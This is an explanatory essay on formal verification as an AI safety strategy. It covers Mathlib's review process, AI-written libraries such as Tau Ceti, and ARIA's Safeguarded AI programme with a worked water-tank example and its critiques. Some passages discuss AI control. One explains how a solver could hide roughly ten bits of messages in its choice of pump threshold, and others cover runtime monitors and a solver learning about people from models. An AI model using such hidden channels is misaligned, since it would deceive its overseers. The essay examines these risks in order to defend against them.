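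*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new shared resource in the spirit of Cyc. Thirty-two people wrote it, including some who worked on Halo. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world, and treats how to encode and use it as the open question.

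Success would also have created a problem for the safety argument, because a library with enough knowledge to interpret vague requests will contain many rules about people. In Lenat and Marcus's main example, Cyc infers that a person watching their daughter's first steps is smiling, using rules about whom people love, what makes them happy and how they show it. A solver with access to such rules would have the model of people that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out. Cyc's rules could still be useful on the translator's side, where people could at least read them, unlike the knowledge inside a language model.

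## Who writes and checks the library: Mathlib's reviewers and Tau Ceti's AI authors

One company built Cyc and kept much of the work secret. Mathlib is developed in public. Anyone can propose a definition or comment on one, but only about 30 maintainers can approve it. In Tau Ceti, the AI-written library that Axiom used for the simple groups, people decide which mathematics to cover and what the reviews should look for. A weak translator has to rely on the definitions it finds, so it matters who checked them and how well.

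### Many definitions, few reviewers

In June 2026, the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* listed 107,386 definitions, 220,675 theorems and 588 contributors. Mathlib had 24,861 definitions and 209 contributors at the end of 2021, according to the community's *2021* retrospective.

Far fewer people check Mathlib than write it. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the library has about 30 maintainers, most of whom fit the work around teaching and other duties. A team of reviewers helps them, and the Lean community's *Mathlib reviewers* page lists 44 people, including Loeffler and Stoll, who formalized the zeta function.

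Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open proposals in summer 2025, many of them waiting for their own authors or for other proposals. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* for the year from October 2025 puts the backlog awaiting review at about 300 proposals, with a median wait of around two weeks, and describes this backlog as the main limit on Mathlib's growth.

The Initiative aims to shorten that wait. Its funding comes from Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets. In July 2025, Renaissance Philanthropy announced his $10 million gift to Mathlib and the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The plan was to hire research mathematicians as a professional editorial team and to be answering 90% of submissions within a week by September 2026. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion, the maintainer Johan Commelin stressed that these paid reviewers would help with the queue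 but that the maintainers would still make the decisions.

Reviewing takes skills that even regular contributors may lack, so money alone does not produce reviewers. The first Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp, held in Stockholm in March 2026, consisted of about four days of lectures and group sessions. Hannah and Rida (2026) describe attending it in *Our Experience at the Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp 2026*. Rida had reviewed proposals for two years but struggled to suggest more than small style changes. One lecture covered how to state definitions and theorems "correctly" for Mathlib. Hannah, who had never reviewed before, found it hard to comment on the work of more experienced people, and learned to phrase doubts as questions about why the author had made a choice.

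### How a definition gets in

A contributor submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can inspect before it becomes part of the library. Lean has to accept the code, and programs called *linters* then look for common problems. One prototype warns about subtraction of natural numbers, because Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. Software labels the pull request by subject and suggests a reviewer. When a reviewer is satisfied, the pull request goes to a maintainer for the final decision, although maintainers can also approve one directly.

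A definition in the Lean community's *The mathlib review queue* (2026) shows what there is to discuss in review. It is for tilings, such as patterns of tiles that cover a plane. Its author had to choose between a *set* of tiles, which can contain each tile only once, and an *indexed family*, which is more like a numbered list. The author chose the family because mathematicians also study tilings that cover the space several times over, where the same tile may appear twice. By 13 May the definition had been in review for 100 days and had 23 comments.

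The other is for directed hypergraphs, networks in which each edge leads from one group of points to another. Its central definition is only a few lines long. After 97 days in review, only two bots had commented. These were among the older entries in the queue, so they don't indicate the typical wait, but a translator who needed directed hypergraphs that spring would have had to improvise.

Lean guarantees that the proofs are correct, so reviewers can concentrate on design. Baanen and colleagues explain that one concept usually has several possible definitions, some much easier to use than others. Reviewers also look for generality. If a proof never uses one of a theorem's assumptions, a linter flags that assumption, and the author can make the theorem more general just by deleting it.

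### What a later change breaks

An approved definition can still change. Mathlib used to have a single term, `OrderedCommMonoid`, for a number system with a commutative operation, such as addition, and an ordering that fits the operation. It now takes three:

```lean
-- before
[OrderedCommMonoid M]

-- after
[CommMonoid M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]
```

The reason was speed. There were many combined terms, because each kind of ordering needed its own version of each kind of algebra, and Lean had to search through all of them. Splitting them cut the time for these searches by 20% and the time to compile all of Mathlib by 6%.

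It also made the translator's task harder, because the translator must now choose three terms instead of one. Lean rejects the old term, but it gives no error if the translator omits the third new one, which connects the ordering to the operation. Without that term, a statement such as "if a ≤ b then a·c ≤ b·c" would still compile but would no longer be true in general.

Most changes are simpler than this one. When somebody renames a definition, the old name normally keeps working for several months, and Lean displays a warning with the new name. Changes to syntax and file names can also break code, and outside projects have to keep up with them. It is hard to combine two projects that use different versions of Mathlib, which is another problem the Mathlib Initiative set out to solve.

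The largest change so far was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which are effectively different languages. A program did a first translation, and volunteers spent ten months getting roughly a million lines to work, at about a dozen files a day. They left more than 5,000 notes at places that needed a workaround. Two years later, around 1,500 remained.

### How often careful people get a statement wrong

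Two collections of formal statements give some idea of how reliable human checking is. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) introduced the Annals Challenge in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They read all 207 papers that this leading journal published from 2020 to mid-2026, excluding corrections and retractions, and rated how hard each main theorem would be to state in Lean, regardless of how hard it was to prove. Over ten months they stated 50 of the theorems by hand, without proofs. AI systems and their users then submitted proofs.

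| Difficulty of stating the theorem | Papers | Stated | Proved by 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Mathlib has every definition) | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (the definitions would be a major research project) | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The first row gives a rare measurement of coverage, with shallow translation rated possible for 40 of 207 papers (19%). Coverage varies a lot between fields. The team stated results from eight of 13 papers in combinatorics but none of 16 on Lie groups and related topics, and many theorems in symplectic geometry were essentially impossible to state.

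The team, which included Buzzard, reviewed every statement in depth, then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for mistakes. The models found real mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations, and the team corrected them before release. By October, nobody had found any more.

In seven other cases the models found that the published theorem lacked an assumption. One theorem gives an upper bound on a positive number, and the bound includes the factor log ℓ. When ℓ = 1 that factor is 0, so the bound is false. The authors obviously meant ℓ to be at least 2 but did not say so.

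Unstated conventions also caused trouble. A "solution" of a differential equation may have to be smooth enough to differentiate, or may only have to satisfy the equation in a weaker, averaged sense, depending on the context. Having both definitions in the library doesn't help a translator choose between them. When the intended meaning was unclear, Browning and colleagues asked the papers' authors.

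The other collection is Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, which grew to 7,559 statements in 2026. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), 1,642 of them are open problems, 2,923 are solved problems, and the rest are tests and other supporting material. People who know both Lean and the subject review every contribution, increasingly with help from AI.

They still miss mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* reports 291 corrected statements that did not match the intended mathematics. Browning and colleagues report 511 such corrections among 3,604 statements as of 2 October, so the two counts must use different methods. Neither figure is an error rate, since one statement may need several corrections and others may contain mistakes that nobody has found. At least 83% of the 291 errors occurred even though the original text was accurate and explicit, so vague sources were a minor cause.

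The project's contributors also write small theorems to test new definitions, and these tests and related basic results make up 36% of the collection. DeepMind runs its prover AlphaProof on the statements, because a surprisingly easy proof or disproof usually means that the statement is wrong.

Erdős Problem 124 shows how such a proof can reveal a mistake. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that Aristotle, an AI prover, solved a weaker version of the problem than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until the trivial proof appeared. *Formal Conjectures* mentions another flaw in its own version, an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof did not use that assumption.

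*OEIS Open* (2026) tested language models on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which a Gemini-based system had translated into Lean. The paper considers mistakes in the Lean statements relatively unlikely because the statements mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations and don't depend on long chains of definitions.

Once people have vetted a whole statement, a translator has almost nothing left to do. When OpenAI announced that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in finite time, its Lean proof used the statement already in Formal Conjectures, with only technical adjustments. Readers therefore didn't have to wonder whether OpenAI had chosen a convenient version of the problem.

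The Annals result is less encouraging about using a weak translator. Experts who worked slowly and used Mathlib's definitions wherever they could still made mistakes in about a fifth of their statements, and it took some of the strongest language models of 2026 to find them. But those models only raised objections, which people then checked. Judging whether ℓ = 1 breaks a theorem is much easier than thinking to try it, so a capable model may be safer as a critic than as a translator.

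### Tau Ceti: AI authors and AI reviewers

Tau Ceti is an attempt to build missing parts of the library much faster. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative support it, and it builds on Mathlib. People write *roadmaps*, documents that set out which definitions and theorems an area needs and in what order. AI systems do the rest:

1. A contributor starts an AI agent, which picks a task from a roadmap and writes the Lean code.
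2. Ordinary programs check that the code compiles, uses no extra axioms and follows the style rules.
3. Other AI systems review it according to written instructions, called *rubrics*. These tell them to look for unfaithful definitions, statements that are true only because they apply to nothing, and difficulties that the author has merely moved elsewhere.
4. The reviewers approve the code, ask for changes or block it. The author's agent responds until they are satisfied.

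AI systems also do much of the upkeep. A program picks a recent version of Mathlib, and agents repair whatever breaks in Tau Ceti. Contributors pay for the computing their agents use, and the organisers hope that large contributors will eventually pay for the reviews.

People still control the roadmaps, the rubrics and the software that runs the project. They can report a faulty definition, but an AI system makes the repair. No person has to read a definition before it enters the library, so Tau Ceti's definitions are not vetted by the standard of Mathlib's reviewers. The project's organisers describe AI-written definitions as initially untrustworthy. They expect trust to grow as further theorems connect the definitions to the rest of mathematics, and they are working on tools to help people audit long chains of definitions, such as those behind Axiom's theorem on the simple groups.

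Tau Ceti therefore still needs a capable model, but most of the difficult translation happens when the library is built rather than when a request is made. Turning a roadmap entry such as "reductive algebraic groups" into Lean is autoformalization, and it is harder than translating most requests.

Replacing the translator with a library still has advantages for the safety argument. A library's author works before anyone has asked a question, so it cannot tailor a definition to a particular person or answer. The library is also a fixed text that people can inspect for months before relying on it, whereas a translator's output may need checking the same day.

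But one wrong definition affects every later statement that uses it. Tau Ceti's author and reviewers may be the same language model, in which case they will tend to overlook the same mistakes. If that model or a closely related one later serves as the solver, it will work on statements whose meaning it helped determine. Human audits of the most-used definitions would reduce all three risks but would bring back the bottleneck Tau Ceti was meant to avoid.

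### The dispute over formalizing fast

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues against formalizing everything as quickly as possible. The seven mathematicians support large-scale formalization and using AI for it, but they object to code that nobody will use.

In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's results on the densest packing of spheres in higher dimensions, which a team of mathematicians was already formalizing. The team tried to clean up the code for the eight-dimensional case but found it easier to throw it away and start again, still with a lot of help from AI. Anthropic also produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines. Buzzard praised it but is continuing his own formalization of a more modern proof, and the seven expect Anthropic's code to have little lasting value.

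Hardly anyone doubted either theorem, so they think the formal versions are worth only what people can do with them afterwards. Filippo Nuccio, a Mathlib maintainer, makes a related argument in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), that the product of formalizing is understanding. Hales, by contrast, most values the consistency and reliability of mathematics, and a machine-checked proof provides those even if nobody builds on it. Avigad and colleagues accept that this assurance mattered for the Navier–Stokes result, because people could barely follow the written proof.

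Their stronger claim is that a bad formalization is worse than none, because they fear it would discourage people from doing the work properly and use up money and goodwill. A weak translator would have the further problem of choosing between definitions if a library contained four slightly different ones for the same notion, as with `Prime` and `Nat.Prime`. Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, lists ten principles from the post, including building on libraries that people manage, avoiding duplication, reviewing additions in public, and not accepting bad code with the idea of fixing it later. Alonso also reports that the seven think most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, and want more resources for both Tau Ceti and Mathlib.

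The case for speed starts from how little effort formalization now takes. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes formalizing several research-level results with collaborators in two to three weeks. One of them, a classic theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, took about 48 hours and came to 414,000 lines. Six months earlier, Armstrong had not expected to formalize his own papers that year.

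Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, argues that waiting to formalize mathematics also has drawbacks. AI systems will soon produce more mathematics than people can read, and other systems can safely build on it only if it is formal. Meanwhile, each project has to formalize its own foundations. One formalization of OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture assumed two known results from number theory and took about 33,000 lines. The version that also proved those results took 1.2 million. Asher supports mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a single public library of all known mathematics. Lichtman estimates that it would contain 10 billion lines, 4,000 times as many as Mathlib. Mathlib took nine years, so people could not write the larger library by hand.

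The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Asher also wants each concept defined once, and concedes that the Fermat code is hard to build on because it proves its prerequisites only in the special cases it needs. Compiling the code takes about five and a half hours on a 96-core machine. The two sides disagree about whether a hasty first version helps. The sphere-packing case suggests that it doesn't, though this is a single case from early 2026. It also shows that a bad version need not prevent a good one, since the team replaced the bad version.

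Proofs are easier to replace than definitions, because a better proof of a theorem doesn't affect anything that uses the theorem. Improving a definition may change the meaning of every statement that uses it or stop those statements from compiling, as happened on a small scale with `OrderedCommMonoid`. Translators need definitions and not proofs, so the argument for going slowly is strongest for the part of the library they depend on.

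Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, released in November 2026, may become the best test of the fast approach. It presents about 16 million lines of AI-written code as a library built for reuse. The library covers the Stacks Project, an online reference work of some 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, a field in which Browning and colleagues had managed to state results from only eight of 54 papers. Each Lean entry links to the numbered passage it formalizes, so a reader can compare a definition with its source. It is too early to know whether mathematicians will adopt the library.

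### When vetting pays for itself

Suppose experts take 20 hours to vet a definition, and checking an improvised one takes 2 hours per use. After 20 ÷ 2 = 10 uses, vetting has saved as much time as it took.

Upkeep makes this less favourable. If the vetted definition also needs an hour of maintenance a year, and people use it u times a year, vetting saves 2u − 1 hours a year and pays off after 20 ÷ (2u − 1) years:

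| Uses per year | Time until vetting pays | Uses by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 months | 10 |
| 5 | 2.2 years | 11 |
| 1 | 20 years | 20 |
| 1 every two years | never | – |

All these figures are invented, and 20 hours is certainly too high for an average Mathlib definition. Mathlib gained about 18,000 definitions a year between the end of 2021 and June 2026, which would have required 180 people working full time at 20 hours per definition. Twenty hours is more plausible for a substantial new concept. That concept would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour, whereas Project Halo's pilot spent $10,000 on each textbook page.

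The calculation also leaves out mistakes. Suppose a quick check misses an error one time in 20, and each missed error wastes 40 hours of work. That adds an average of 2 hours to every use of an improvised definition. If vetting caught all such errors, it would make up for the time it takes after five uses instead of ten. Vetting will miss some, as the Annals audit showed, but correcting a shared definition fixes it for everyone.

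Basic notions pass the threshold easily because every definition built on them counts as another use. Browning and colleagues used much the same reasoning, but without the calculation. They added new definitions to Mathlib if others might need them and kept the few that mattered only to one paper in their own files.

AI could shift the threshold in either direction. If it made both vetting and rechecking ten times faster, the threshold would still be ten uses. If it only shortened the recheck, from 2 hours to 12 minutes, a definition would need 100 uses to justify 20 hours of expert time, and many specialised definitions will never be used that often.

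## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme: modelling languages for the physical world

Mathlib builds on definitions that mathematicians have already agreed on. An AI system that runs a water supply or a power grid needs a formal description of pumps, weather and customers, and no library like Mathlib exists for those. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is paying for languages in which people could write such descriptions. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and is one of a family of proposals known as *Guaranteed Safe AI*.

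### World model, safety specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the approach by three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Whoever writes the world model and the specification is the translator, and the AI system that searches for a safe design and its proof is the solver.

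Each component could have several kinds of author:

| Component | Possible authors |
|---|---|
| World model | engineers, as for aircraft controllers; language models that write programs for experts to audit; machine learning from data |
| Safety specification | people; AI systems that assemble it from parts people have audited; machine learning, for concepts that are hard to define |
| Verifier | AI systems search for the proof; a short program written by people checks it |

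The proof needs the least trust because, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of code are enough to check it and nobody has to understand it. The world model is harder to build. They expect engineers to be able to write one by hand for well-understood settings, but not for systems that deal directly with people, the economy or an ecosystem.

They also rank ways of writing specifications by how safe each would be if it worked. At level 5 of 7, AI systems write the specification from parts that people have audited, which is roughly what Tau Ceti would offer if people checked all its definitions. At level 7, the specification would encode everything people might want in every situation.

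### A tank with a pump

Suppose a tank supplies a few households, and an AI system has to design the controller for its pump. A complete formal version of the task, with a solution, could look like this:

```
WORLD MODEL
  tank      holds 1000 litres, starts with 500
  pump      adds 9 to 11 litres a minute when on, nothing when off
  demand    households draw 0 to 6 litres a minute
  sensor    reports the true level once a minute

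SAFETY SPECIFICATION
  always    level <= 1000

CONTROLLER (from the solver)
  pump on if the reading is below 900, otherwise off

CERTIFICATE (from the solver)
  always    level <= 911
```

The verifier checks two cases. If the reading is below 900, at most 11 litres arrive before the next reading, so the level stays below 911. If the reading is 900 or more, the pump is off and the level can't rise. The tank therefore never overflows. A controller that switched the pump off at 995 would fail, because the level could go from 994 to 1,005 in a minute when nobody draws water.

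The demand line gives limits but no probabilities, and the proof has to work for any behaviour within those limits. This is called *nondeterminism*, and it lets engineers model things they cannot predict.

The proof applies to the real tank only as long as the model describes the tank accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, the guarantee holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-minute steps, this lower bound for a year is 59% if ε is one in a million and 99.95% if ε is one in a billion.

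### A language for writing modelling languages

The tank needs about ten terms, but ARIA wants models from many fields that can be joined. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, gives the example of a lockdown in an epidemic model changing demand in a power-grid model.

The programme's original thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposes a *meta-ontology*, a framework in which people can list the kinds of things in a particular field and their relationships. Differential equations are an existing example. They contain no terms for pumps or viruses, but people use them to describe both. Dalrymple rejects writing one such list by hand for the whole world because it would never end, a view that Cyc's history gives some support.

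Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, kept this aim in the thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*. The common language should be able to express:

- quantities that vary continuously, such as a water level, alongside on-off switches
- random events with known probabilities, and unknowns with only limits
- neural networks, since the controller may be one
- specifications about time, probability and what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing

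The design relies on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. Many modelling languages can be drawn as boxes and arrows that follow certain rules, and category theory provides general ways to join such diagrams. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the basis of the database language SQL. ARIA's *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024) made the same comparison earlier.

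A meta-ontology saves a translator less work than Mathlib does, because its experts vet the rules for defining terms such as "pump" but not the definitions themselves. Somebody still has to write and check the terms for each field, and until then, translating a request about that field is not shallow.

Dalrymple planned to give much of this work to language models. Some would question scientists about a system, some would extract equations from papers or measurements from spreadsheets, and others would help the people affected formulate the specification. Each model would propose small changes, and people would audit every one. The plan limits these models to roughly human ability, while the AI systems that search for proofs or control equipment could be much stronger. The safety argument for a simple translator relies on one far less capable than these models, so using them is acceptable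 only if the audits work.

By 2026, the expected volume of machine-written models had grown. Ammann wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and direct their attention where it matters most. A small team could then supervise a much larger fleet of AI agents.

As of December 2026, ARIA says it is still building and testing the toolkit. It lists 22 projects on the theory of the languages, of which 15 were active and seven closed in August 2026. Together, the projects are supposed to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation.

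People can already try CatColab, a related program for building models together, developed by the Topos Institute. The institute's UK branch gets most of its money from ARIA, according to *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025). *Category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025) describes the aim as letting anyone "from citizen to scientist" contribute in a language they find comfortable. A user chooses one of several logics, which determines the types of boxes and arrows a diagram can contain. In slides for the *Second Virtual Workshop on Double Categories*, a developer warned that the software was "pre-alpha", meaning at a very early stage.

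MCP Market's *CatColab Collaborative Category Theory* lists stock-and-flow diagrams among its features. The tank would fit easily into one as a stock of water with one flow in and one flow out. Even a weak translator could probably draw that diagram, but someone would have to measure the limits of 11 and 6 litres.

The team on one ARIA project interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, then wrote a library and mathematical models of the processes they described. As with the aircraft engine requirements, much of the work was finding out what the experts meant.

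### From power grids to cybersecurity

The original plan had three strands. Tooling would produce the languages and software, machine learning would train AI systems to use them, and applications would demonstrate the result on systems such as power grids. In early 2025, ARIA offered £14.2 million for the platform's software and user interface, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI: Technical Areas 1.2 + 1.3*. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding under the applications strand that spring.

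In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand and moved its £18 million to tooling. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary models would soon have many of the skills the strand was meant to develop.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It let the existing projects run to their scheduled end and said it might extend a few. By December, it was backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. ARIA says a further call is open and a separate team will try to break into each verified system.

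The original thesis included the hope of an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann says the programme also changed direction because this consensus had become less likely to arrive in time. The programme will end in late 2027, and its longer-term goals still include physical systems and scientific models.

### Short statements can leave things out

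One safety argument for curated terms is that a short statement in familiar words leaves little room for unnoticed mistakes. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the related point that people with different interests can all inspect an explicit specification. It is harder to tell how a set of written principles affects a language model trained to follow them.

The tank's specification, "always level <= 1000", is short and familiar, but a controller that never turns the pump on satisfies it while the households run out of water. Adding a second line, "always level >= 200", would rule out this controller, since the level could fall from 500 to 200 in 50 minutes with the pump off. The reader has to think about what the tank is for to notice that the second line is missing, because even a careful reading of the first line does not reveal it.

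Assumptions in the world model can also be easy to read but incomplete. The model here assumes that sensors never stick. If the real sensor sticks at 850, the controller leaves the pump on and the tank may overflow within 14 minutes, even though the proof is still correct.

Ammann would add a monitor that compares the readings with the model while the system runs. When the pump is on, the level has to rise by at least 9 − 6 = 3 litres a minute. A reading that stays at 850 therefore contradicts the model, and the monitor can switch to a simple backup that turns the pump off. A sensor that drifts slowly would be harder to detect.

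General terms can hide larger problems. Dalrymple illustrates the planned language with a specification about harm, which in simplified notation is:

```
Probability( for some person v:
               Harmed(v) if the AI controller runs
               and not Harmed(v) if it does nothing )  <  0.0001
```

The specification requires less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the controller harms someone who would have been fine without it. Suppose `Harmed` covers both a flooded house and a house without water. If the controller does nothing, the pump stays off and no household has water. Nobody would have been fine without the controller, so a controller that floods every house meets the specification.

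Dalrymple offers the formula only as an example, and a better definition could treat the two harms separately. Still, a reader who checked the formula against the English sentence would find that they match. The fault comes from how the comparison interacts with a broad definition, and it is hard to see even in three lines.

So curated terms make wrong conditions easier to find but do little to reveal missing ones. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to generate surprising consequences and counterexamples, such as the flooded houses. In the Annals Challenge, language models found mistakes that experts had missed, which supports this idea.

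### What the vocabulary reveals about people

The other safety argument is that a fixed vocabulary limits what a solver can be told about people. The tank model represents people only as "0 to 6 litres a minute". Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way, as a set of possibilities that the proof must cover. They doubt anyone could write a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be a form of general AI.

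However, a vague model can lead engineers to build more than they need. Suppose the pump needs two hours of maintenance every night. If the model allows households to draw up to 6 litres a minute at any hour, the tank must hold 720 litres in reserve. If the model included a limit of 1 litre a minute at night, 120 litres would be enough. An engineer who wants a smaller tank will add the night-time limit, and the solver can then infer when people sleep. One fact like this is harmless, but a library for a whole city would contain thousands of such facts.

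Some tasks also require models of people. Dalrymple and colleagues include people's preferences and objectives in the world model for self-driving cars. Their household robot adapts to a person's special needs, and their medical system has a model of the human body. Rich libraries for these fields would provide much of the information that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to withhold.

The specification adds to this, because it is meant to record what people find acceptable. ARIA funded six teams to work on questions such as how specifications can reflect society's values. A solver given such a specification receives information about what people value, which is the most worrying kind in Kumar and Garrabrant's argument.

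A solver could also use its answers to influence people or pass on hidden messages. With both limits on the water level in place, any whole-number threshold from 206 to 989 is safe, so the solver has 784 choices, enough to encode almost ten bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, much as Djinnlang does. If the solver must give the highest safe threshold, for instance, only 989 is correct, and it can choose only whether to answer. Where a unique answer is impractical, Ammann would limit how much information the choice can carry.

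Restricting the vocabulary also doesn't change what the solver has already learned. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a solver that works only with a theorem prover and learns only from mathematics and computer science, but Dalrymple's plan for the programme builds the AI components on frontier models, which have already learned a great deal about people. A restricted vocabulary is much more effective with a solver like AlphaGeometry's.

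A commenter on Ammann's reply asks how anyone could put sound limits on human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for open conversation, including chatbots, and for most problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It is better suited to systems like the water supply, where the behaviour of many people averages out or can be described by a simple range.

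### Fields without agreed definitions

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that the whole approach applies a mathematical method to fields that cannot support it. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Social concepts are even harder to formalise. "Misinformation", for example, has no clear definition, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

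Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its landing software, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only around 20% of the risk.

Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. He argues that predicting what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed initial measurements of it. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but sees little sign that it will soon supply the models and measurements.

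Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as its limits are correct. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, there is no need to simulate a human body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as the tank's controller stops the pump earlier than it usually needs to.

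Others think Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the one the proposal makes. Martínez Suñé, who now works on the programme at ARIA, points out that a specification can limit the probability of harm without requiring it to be zero. David Manheim, in a comment on Dickson's essay, notes that Dalrymple and colleagues wrote of machines that cannot make *certain* pathogens. Ruling out certain pathogens is a much narrower task than recognizing every harmful sequence.

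These replies address the demand for exact prediction but leave open how anyone knows the limits are correct. A proof can show that Mathlib's definition of a prime agrees with the school definition, but not that a real pump never adds more than 11 litres a minute. Someone has to measure the pump, which may change with age or after a repair. For the virus test, biologists would need to know that they had listed every relevant protein and every way into a cell. A formal library for physical systems therefore needs continued measurement as well as expert review.

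Another commenter on Ammann's reply calls it "risible" to think that useful and correct limits are feasible. Whether they are depends on the field. Engineers have long worked with safe limits for pumps and bridges, but nothing comparable exists for the effects of a chatbot's answer. The commenter adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is too harsh, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests.

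The two sides disagree less about where the method applies than their language suggests. Dalrymple asked for applications in fields that scientists already understand in principle, where the difficulty is mainly the number of components. Ammann likewise wants fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour. Power grids and supply chains may meet these conditions, and Dickson's argument is most convincing for fields that don't.

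ARIA's change of direction will leave much of this disagreement untested. The eight cybersecurity projects can show whether AI makes proofs about software and hardware much easier to produce, which is the claim Dickson was most willing to accept. They will provide less evidence on whether experts and language models can write trustworthy models of a power grid. That evidence has to come from the earlier application projects, and ARIA has cancelled the round that would have built on them.
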